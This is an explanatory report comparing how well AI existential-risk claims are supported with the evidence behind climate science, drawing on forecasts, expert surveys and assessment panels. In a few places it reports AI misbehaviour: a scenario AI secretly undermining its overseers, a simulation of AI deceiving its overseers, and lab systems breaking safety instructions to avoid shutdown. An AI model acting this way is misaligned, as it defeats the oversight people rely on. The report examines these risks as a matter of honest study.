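Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives 3.4°C. The IPCC also uses the warming measured since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates, so its best estimate is a little lower, at 3°C. It considers 2.5 to 4°C likely and 2 to 5°C very likely.

The first two steps are basic physics, and nearly all the serious uncertainty is in the feedbacks, above all in clouds. With every other row at its central estimate, varying clouds across their range changes the estimated warming from 2.3°C to 6.1°C. The range extends further at the high end because the total is in the denominator, so each equal step towards zero adds more warming than the last. Forster and colleagues are virtually certain that the true figure is above 1.5°C but cannot rule out more than 5°C.

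Scientists can also use data to reject some of the computer models' results. On average, the newest generation of models predicted more warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide than the previous one, partly because of how some of them treated clouds. Forster and colleagues found that some of the models predicting the most warming matched recent warming and ancient temperatures less well, and they settled on a narrower range than the models gave.

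### Where the physics stops

The calculation gives a temperature, and economists then have to estimate how losses grow with warming. They often do this by studying how past weather affected harvests and incomes, then extending the pattern to temperatures no modern society has lived through. They also have to guess how rich people will be and how well they will adapt. Different guesses lead to very different estimates of the losses, and economists have nothing like the table of feedbacks to narrow the range.

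Estimates of the chance of societal collapse are weaker still. They depend on how governments respond to failed harvests, migration and each other's actions, and nobody has a tested equation for those responses. Even within the physics, Forster and colleagues have low confidence that the climate's feedbacks could shift suddenly on a global scale, and low confidence in any estimate of the temperature at which they would.

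The claim that doubling carbon dioxide will warm the world by about 3°C has excellent support, but the claim that this warming will end civilisation has very little, even if campaigners cite "the science" for both. Comparing the warming estimate with the case for human extinction from AI is therefore slightly unfair to AI researchers. A closer comparison is with the claim about collapse, which the physics does not establish either.

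### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. He said that COVID and climate change had models people could inspect and test against data, but that he had found none for AI in about 20 years of serious discussion. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post with extracts from the interview, quotes him inviting the people who worry about AI to "join the discourse of science".

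Part of Cowen's complaint was that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description he reposted on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). In November 2023, a column in Advisor Perspectives likewise complained that people were asking the world to stop a major technology "on the basis of very little confirmed research", without the peer-reviewed literature that climate arguments have.

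Cowen was right about the published climate models, but those are models of temperature. He asked the AI side for a model of how the world ends, which climate scientists don't have either. He wanted the assumptions written down for others to inspect and the model tested against data. Anyone can do the first, but no one can test a model of extinction against data until it is too late, so people can test only its earlier steps.

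One commenter under the forum post thought a formal model was the wrong thing to ask for. The commenter imagined someone ten million years ago claiming that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The claim would have had to rest on speculative stories about inventions such as weapons. The example shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it, but it helps much less in deciding which unmodelled dangers are real, because the commenter picked the one ape whose relatives came to dominate the world. The same sort of story about almost any other animal would have been wrong.

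Another commenter wanted a model of one step, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In the video game Factorio, mining machines produce the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can also improve itself, but it obviously won't keep improving exponentially. Whether AI research is more like the mining machines or the compiler depends on how much capability each extra unit of effort adds, which researchers can partly measure. The commenter offered $300 for a model and suggested checking that it did not also predict that AI would have destroyed everyone in 1982.

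A third commenter built a small simulation in which AI systems at first became better aligned with human aims, then rapidly became less aligned once they were better at deceiving people than people were at overseeing them. The commenter says Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, since the result follows from the programmer's assumptions.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of three debates about AI, found that the disagreement over extinction was about what AI will do and what will follow from it, not about which outcomes are desirable. A model of how AI could cause harm, if both sides trusted it, could therefore bring them closer to agreement.

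Researchers are still a long way from a tested model that links causes to harm from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act tells companies to use it. Most work on catastrophic risk is still qualitative. The obvious method to borrow comes from nuclear power, where a 1975 US study of reactor safety worked backwards from an accident such as core damage to the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers can give each failure and error a probability and combine them. But this requires a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail, and no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment.

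### What scaling laws predict

Some equations about AI do have extensive data behind them. Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss, the score for its mistakes in predicting text, falls as developers use a bigger model, more data and more computing power. A common form is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to their results. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Computing power enters indirectly, because the amount needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D.

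Suppose α is 0.3. Making the model ten times larger then halves the second term, and another tenfold increase halves it again. The returns shrink predictably, so a company can estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

This equation makes a quantitative prediction of loss from something developers control. Loss is an intermediate result, like the output of the forcing formula, but nobody can convert it into an amount of danger. Time horizons have the same problem. Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a model that lowers it has become better at predicting what a swindler would write as well as what a doctor would. The equation also leaves out the aims a system acquires in training and the access people give it afterwards. Its fitted numbers change when developers find better training methods, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths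 now as it did in Tyndall's laboratory in 1859.

### The AI 2027 model

Forecasters who want dates have to add more steps. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses human programmers, then surpasses human AI researchers, and then becomes superintelligent, all within months in 2027. One of the AI systems in the scenario is misaligned and secretly undermines the people overseeing it.

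The forecasting model behind the scenario relied heavily on extending METR's time horizons. Its forecast depended greatly on whether their growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If each takes 10 percent less time, all the doublings together can take no more than ten times as long as the first. A horizon that first doubled in six months would become infinite within five years, even if it started at a few seconds. A forecaster who assumes this kind of growth has therefore already assumed that the milestone will arrive fairly soon. An outside critic found several faults in the model, and Eli Lifland, one of its authors, accepted some of them. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, while the model's was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

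The authors have since rebuilt the model twice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They are trying to date the arrival of an automated coder, which is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and they aren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to it. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version,

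months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That would put an automated coder 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months away. But the present figure is disputed. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The low end of a METR study was 1.04, which would lengthen it to 44 months, though METR thinks its study underestimated the effect. The forecast therefore varies by more than two and a half years depending on a quantity that people should be able to measure now.

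Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three extrapolations, and they admit that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. The IPCC also uses judgement, but some of its evidence, such as the temperatures of past ice ages, is independent of its scientists' views.

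To their credit, the forecasters publish their revisions and grade themselves. They estimate that progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they list misses, including a consolidation of China's AI companies that hasn't happened. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters also say that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. The dates are therefore projections, and a slowdown imposed by governments would not count against them. All the dates are for capabilities, and the model does not calculate the takeover in *AI 2027*, which is part of the written story.

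### Carlsmith's six probabilities

The closest AI counterpart to the full climate calculation is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which covers the steps from capability to catastrophe. Carlsmith, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

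| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
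| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5 percent. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40 to 50 percent gives 8 percent, and lowering both to 30 percent gives 2.9 percent. Many reasonable people would move these two premises by 20 points, which gives results from 1.3 to 11.6 percent.

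The climate calculation also produced a wide range when only the cloud estimate varied, so width alone isn't the problem with Carlsmith's figure. Climate scientists got their cloud range from satellites and simulations, and they can use the measured warming of the past century to rule out parts of it. Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise is his judgement after a long and careful discussion, and nobody has a measurement that could show it should have been 20. Progress in AI since 2021 makes the first premise much easier to accept, but raising it to 95 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives an overall probability of 7.5 percent. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if people were nearly certain about capability.

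Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and says that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for being worried about AI. He also suspects that detailed pictures of the future like his are usually wrong. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Revising an estimate is no fault, but his has been less stable than the central estimate of climate sensitivity, which was 3°C in both 1979 and 2021.

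Multiplying the premises' probabilities may also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the structure makes safety look like the default. One could instead list the things that must all go right. If there were four, each with a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least one went wrong would be 34 percent. The same person could find both sets of inputs plausible, which is a good reason to distrust a result from either method alone.

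### The attempt to model the disagreement

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software, described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023). Users can enter their own six probabilities, compare them with those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and decide how much weight to give broader considerations, such as the reliability of long-range forecasts. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15 percent, but their estimates varied enormously. In a graph elsewhere in the article, fitted to the spread of opinion, half of expert estimates fall below 1 percent. The two displays may use different settings, but a reader could quote either as what experts think.

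Martin and colleagues mainly want to help people find out where they disagree. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. A workshop on the AI model found weak points, including the requirement that AI first cause $1 trillion of damage. Participants thought this step was odd because an AI system might take over through manipulation and economic pressure without first causing a visible disaster.

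Readers disagreed about whether this met Cowen's challenge. One argued that it did because it set out the causal steps, and that nobody uses equations for political steps anyway. Analysts estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan with war games and expert opinion, and epidemiologists could model the spread of COVID much better than the public's response to it. Another replied that an economist would want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and thieves, and that surveying experts is different. The first reader pointed out that climate research has the same gap, since no economic model can predict how governments would respond to waves of refugees, so researchers have to consult experts. It is fair to call MTAIR's software a model that people can inspect, which is half of what Cowen wanted, but it still has no data to test the later steps against.

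### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid too large for anyone to have seen one hit, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. No such theory exists for the technology and politics on which AI risk depends. The third is personal judgement, but estimates differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 percent,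 while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A good track record can't show who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk at least 10,000-fold, yet telling the two apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better by erring high.

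They argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people, for example by stopping them from releasing open AI models, without giving reasons those people can examine. They don't count a number based on someone's intuition as such a reason, though they don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. Hickman added that probabilities complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI systems, but it doesn't answer the problem of the two forecasters, because being right about progress is weak evidence of being right about a rare disaster.

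Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something and doesn't require a set of past cases. That account of probability is fair, but it gives an official no reason to adopt someone else's estimate. The Bayesian view is more useful against the opposite mistake, which is to leave AI alone because nobody can defend a number. An official who does that is relying on an undefended guess that the risk is small, since estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is 10 percent are also too unreliable to show that it is one in a million.

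## How far experts agree, and who assesses the evidence

Readers who can't check a calculation can still ask whether the people able to check it agree. Climate campaigners have long cited a figure of 97 percent agreement, and people who warn about AI cite surveys of researchers in much the same way. But the AI surveys collect guesses about something that may never happen, whereas the climate figure comes from counting published findings about something that already has.

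### How researchers counted the climate consensus

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published an early count of the climate literature in 2004. The 97 percent figure comes from a later count that John Cook and colleagues published in 2013. *More than 99.9% of studies agree* (Ramanujan, 2021) describes it as the share of studies from 1991 to 2012 that supported the idea that humans are altering the climate. Cook's team counted papers, but people often quote the figure as a share of climate scientists, as Pinker did in his reply to Torres.

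Lynas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for newer work. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and rated the abstracts. Four were skeptical, openly or by implication, that humans are causing the warming. They also searched the whole set for keywords common in skeptical papers and found 28 such papers. Four in 3,000 is 0.13 percent, and sampling error could raise that to about 0.35 percent, so it is safe to say that greater than 99 percent of the papers are not skeptical.

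The 99 percent figure is less reliable as a measure of how many papers agree. Lynas and colleagues give the consensus as a share of all the papers, so a study of crop yields that never discusses the cause of warming counts towards it. Ramanujan's headline therefore claims slightly too much. A skeptic could also suspect journals of rejecting dissenting papers. That would be a serious worry if the papers were the only evidence, but outsiders can repeat the measurements, and the physicist who led Berkeley Earth did so because he doubted them.

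There is agreement across the papers that humans are causing the present warming, but not on how much damage it will do, what governments should do about it or whether civilisation will survive it. The papers mostly do not address those questions. Cass can therefore accept the physical science and reject climate catastrophism without contradiction. Anyone who says that 97 percent of scientists expect a catastrophe is misquoting the figure.

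### What the AI researchers answered

For AI, the most cited survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Grace's team wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI risk, the team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague.

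Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question about extinction, all of which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

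Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so the probability of destruction by that route can't be higher than the probability of destruction by AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances overall. The estimates came from different random groups of the same researchers, so the groups' answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves. The means are closer, and people often choose 5 or 10 as an answer, so a small difference in opinion could move the median from one to the other.

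Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included the odds of some rare events for comparison.

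Some of the 2023 forecasts have already proved wrong. The respondents expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. AI systems had done both by 2026. Knowing how AI works did not make these researchers good at predicting its progress. This doesn't show that their extinction estimates are too low, since a person can underestimate how fast a technology will advance and still overestimate its dangers.

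### Why a median is not a consensus

A median of 5 percent doesn't show how closely respondents agree, because it could result from everyone answering 5 percent or from nearly half answering zero and nearly half answering 50. On the first version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19 percent or more, while half gave 5 percent or less. Prominent individuals disagree even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, puts Yampolskiy's estimate at 99 percent and that of Yann LeCun, another well-known AI researcher, at effectively zero.

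Both sides can quote the same survey. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and about 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The survey is weak support for a slowdown, because 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic and 38 percent said faster progress would. Respondents came closest to agreeing about research, with 70 percent wanting society to give AI safety work a higher priority. That figure is a better one for advocates to quote than the one on extremely bad outcomes, because it shows majority support for a modest proposal.

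The extinction medians were also 5 and 10 percent in the 2022 round of the survey, on the two wordings used in both years. ChatGPT was released in the 14 months between the rounds, and the expected date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years closer. The extinction figure could reasonably stay the same if the risk depends on whether such machines arrive and not on when. Respondents may also be using the number to express unease. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests something similar, that inside a lab 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as a literal probability, like the chance of a plane crashing.

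The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In its 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The institute now runs a three-year panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

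In 2026 experts and superforecasters gave similar AI timelines. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Members of the two groups can apparently expect similar technology at about the same time and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone, although an earlier panel answered the extinction question.

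The institute also asks short-range questions, so some of its forecasts can soon be checked against results. The median forecasts for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026, at an 80 percent success rate, were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR's November estimate of about a working week is for a 50 percent success rate, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that all three groups underestimated progress.

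Even careful surveyors make mistakes with question wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on its LEAP panel after a reader found an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's views, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. When summarizing a survey, it is easy to confuse what experts believe with what they think other experts believe. On extinction, the institute's ninth round in 2026 used a more precise question than Grace's, so forecasters were at least estimating the same event. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the round asked about a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population, first from any source and then directly from AI.

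Climate scientists would probably also differ widely if asked for the probability that warming will end civilisation, so the spread in AI researchers' answers doesn't make them less competent. Climate scientists agree about the cause of warming because the warming has happened and they could test possible causes against it. The comparable question for AI is what systems have already done, and agreement on that is much easier to find.

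### Who counts as an expert

Experts on AI include people who build the systems, people who study how they might go wrong, and skilled forecasters. Field compared some of these groups. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies, about 10 percent. He found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool its users can control and the other that it is an agent that may escape control. The averages below use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

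| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gaps are wide, but the sample of safety researchers is tiny. They made up 9.3 percent of the respondents, or about ten people. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field belonged.

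Field's main finding is that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that communication should begin with better teaching of such concepts. That would follow if respondents were less worried because they knew less, but people who study an idea in depth are often those who already found it convincing, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern: people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it.

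A climate skeptic could also object that worried people are the ones who become climatologists. But their choice of career doesn't change temperature readings, and most of the old projections matched the later warming. AI safety researchers have no comparable record on loss of control. Their views are worth hearing because they have spent the most time on the question, but a vote among them would mostly reflect who joined the field.

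Most people who received these surveys didn't answer, and those who did may differ from the rest. Grace's team looked for such differences and found none large enough to change the results much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on an earlier, similar survey from 2019, found that respondents had weaker publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, so company researchers, who see the newest systems first, were under-represented.

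Employment can bias a view in either direction. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down the danger. Yet some people took Hubinger's warning as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, as Axios reports. If a financial motive can explain both calm and alarm, knowing the motive doesn't help much in judging either.

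### How the IPCC and the two AI bodies work

Unlike a survey, which collects opinions, an assessment body reads the evidence and has to defend what it writes. At the IPCC, governments first meet in a plenary of all member states to set the rules and help define the questions. Scientists then draft the chapters, experts and governments review them, and government delegates finally approve the summary for policymakers. The scientists remain responsible for the conclusions. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a full cycle takes six to seven years.

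Delegates approve that summary line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Oweke says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But the procedure also makes it harder for a government to claim afterwards that activists wrote the summary, because it has agreed to every line.

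The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. As Bengio and colleagues describe the process for the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 writes the text, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers take up comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, which governments do not have to approve.

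The contributors have different views of the danger. The writers included Kapoor, who argues that governments should not act on extinction probabilities, and the senior advisers included Narayanan and Acemoglu as well as Hinton. This mixed group wrote that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. An advocate can cite the report for the claim that informed people take the possibility seriously, but not for a consensus that it will happen.

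The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to its *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General nominated 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. They elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

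The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and plans its next annual report for May 2027. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It called the report's content a "broad consensus" and added that no member need endorse every point. Because this agreement covers observed behaviour and the present state of safeguards, it is more like the climate consensus than any p(doom) is, though it is the judgement of 40 people after five months' work.

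Tucker and colleagues think the wording hides too much. They argue that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and that 40 experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about a good deal. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but relies on such evidence itself. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and it has published no declarations of individual members' interests. The IPCC does not publish individual declarations either, but a standing committee reviews them.

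Two months later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. None of this proves that anyone distorted a finding, and Tucker's group says the same of the missing disclosures. But readers need to be able to check a panel's independence when it asks for trust on that basis.

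The two AI bodies also share members. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel. Similar conclusions from the two should therefore count as somewhat stronger evidence than a single report, but weaker evidence than two independent reports.

### Speaking of consensus too early

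Critics of the AI warnings complain that advocates invoke the climate consensus before they have a consensus of their own. The complaint is fair against Yampolskiy, who assumes a consensus when he makes the charge of denial, and against anyone who presents a median of 5 percent as what "the experts" believe.

Advocates can reply that the IPCC dates from 1988, seven years before it first reported a discernible human influence on climate. If governments had waited for agreement before setting up a body to assess the evidence, they would have started many years late. Both AI bodies describe a similar difficulty, which they call the evidence dilemma. New AI systems arrive faster than evidence about them, so officials who wait for that evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

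The reply is a good argument for assessing AI early, but it does not justify claiming agreement before it exists. The IPCC is an awkward precedent for anyone who makes that claim, because in 1990 it said openly what it could not yet detect. Founding a panel also shows only that governments thought the question worth asking, since the danger may turn out to be small.

Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, separates the two claims better than most. Chatonsky, an Australian company director who invests in AI firms, concedes that the probability of catastrophe is uncertain and the mechanism contested, and argues from that uncertainty for an AI panel modelled on the IPCC. The panel would be a UN-sponsored scientific body that the labs can't influence, but the General Assembly had already appointed a body meant to fit that description four months earlier. The proposed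 panel would also publish assessments perhaps every six months, which would leave little time for the long reviews that give the IPCC's reports their authority.

The UN panel faced that trade-off in September, when it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened about two months earlier. Oweke says that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

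## Whether AI companies behave as fossil fuel companies did

People who make the ignored-warning argument often blame oil and coal companies for decades of delay on climate change, and some expect AI companies to cause similar delay on AI risk. The charge is organized denial, a funded effort to make the public and officials doubt evidence of a product's harm. Leaked plans and company archives show fairly well how this worked in the oil industry.

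### How the oil industry sold doubt

Cigarette companies developed the method of asking for more evidence instead of fighting research findings directly. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 where US tobacco executives chose this approach after research on smoking had raised the prospect of regulation.

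Oreskes, the historian who made the early count of climate papers, wrote *Merchants of Doubt* about this strategy with Erik Conway. She explains why it works in *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. Anyone who says that the Earth isn't warming will lose the argument, because the evidence is overwhelming. Someone who says only that the science is very uncertain is harder to answer, since honest scientists have to admit some uncertainty. If the scientists then agree to a public debate, the audience concludes that the question is still open.

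Oreskes and Conway found that four physicists who attacked climate science had also attacked the science on tobacco. The four had become prominent through Cold War work on weapons and rockets, and their papers showed that they feared regulation would lead to communism. Organized denial therefore attracted people who believed in a cause as well as companies protecting their profits.

Geoffrey Supran, who studies the fossil fuel industry's archives, told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon set out in 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. A 1989 Exxon memo recommended more emphasis on the cost of dealing with the greenhouse effect. In 1991 coal companies and electric utilities adopted the aim "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

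The most detailed plan dates from April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol. Walker (1998) circulated a draft, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, on behalf of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association. The team included people from Exxon, Chevron, a large electric utility and several think tanks. They reasoned that opponents of the treaty had argued mainly about its cost, which made the United States look selfish, and that attacking the science would put the country in a stronger moral position. They were encouraged by a poll in which 58 percent of respondents said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human cause of climate change.

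The team listed several conditions under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When". Average citizens and the media would have to recognize uncertainties in climate science, and supporters of the treaty would have to appear "out of touch with reality". The team wanted to recruit and train five scientists with no long history in the climate debate, and to send materials to schools. It also proposed to spend $600,000 on media relations and $5 million, over at least two years, on a data centre that would rival the IPCC. It would measure progress partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about the science.

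The plan soon leaked, and a member of the House of Representatives attacked it in a speech on April 27 (Congressional Record, 1998). It was a draft that still needed funding, so it is better evidence of what the team wanted to do than of what they did. It also doesn't prove that they were lying, because they wrote that "most true climate scientists" agreed with them. Showing that a company knew its claims were false requires evidence of what its own scientists had told it.

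### What Exxon's scientists had calculated

That evidence exists for Exxon. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 published papers and found 16 temperature projections, dated from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. The paper tested all 16 with the method that Hausfather and colleagues had applied to academic projections.

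They report that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on how the projections are counted. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) matched the later warming. Some of the 16 were high, middle and low versions of one forecast, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. The average skill score was 67 percent, close to the 69 percent that Hausfather and colleagues found for academic projections. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age. They expected the human effect on temperature to become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC first reported a discernible influence in 1995.

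The company's leaders instead told the public that the science was uncertain. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In a 2005 television interview he brought up sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still describing the main drivers of climate change as uncertain.

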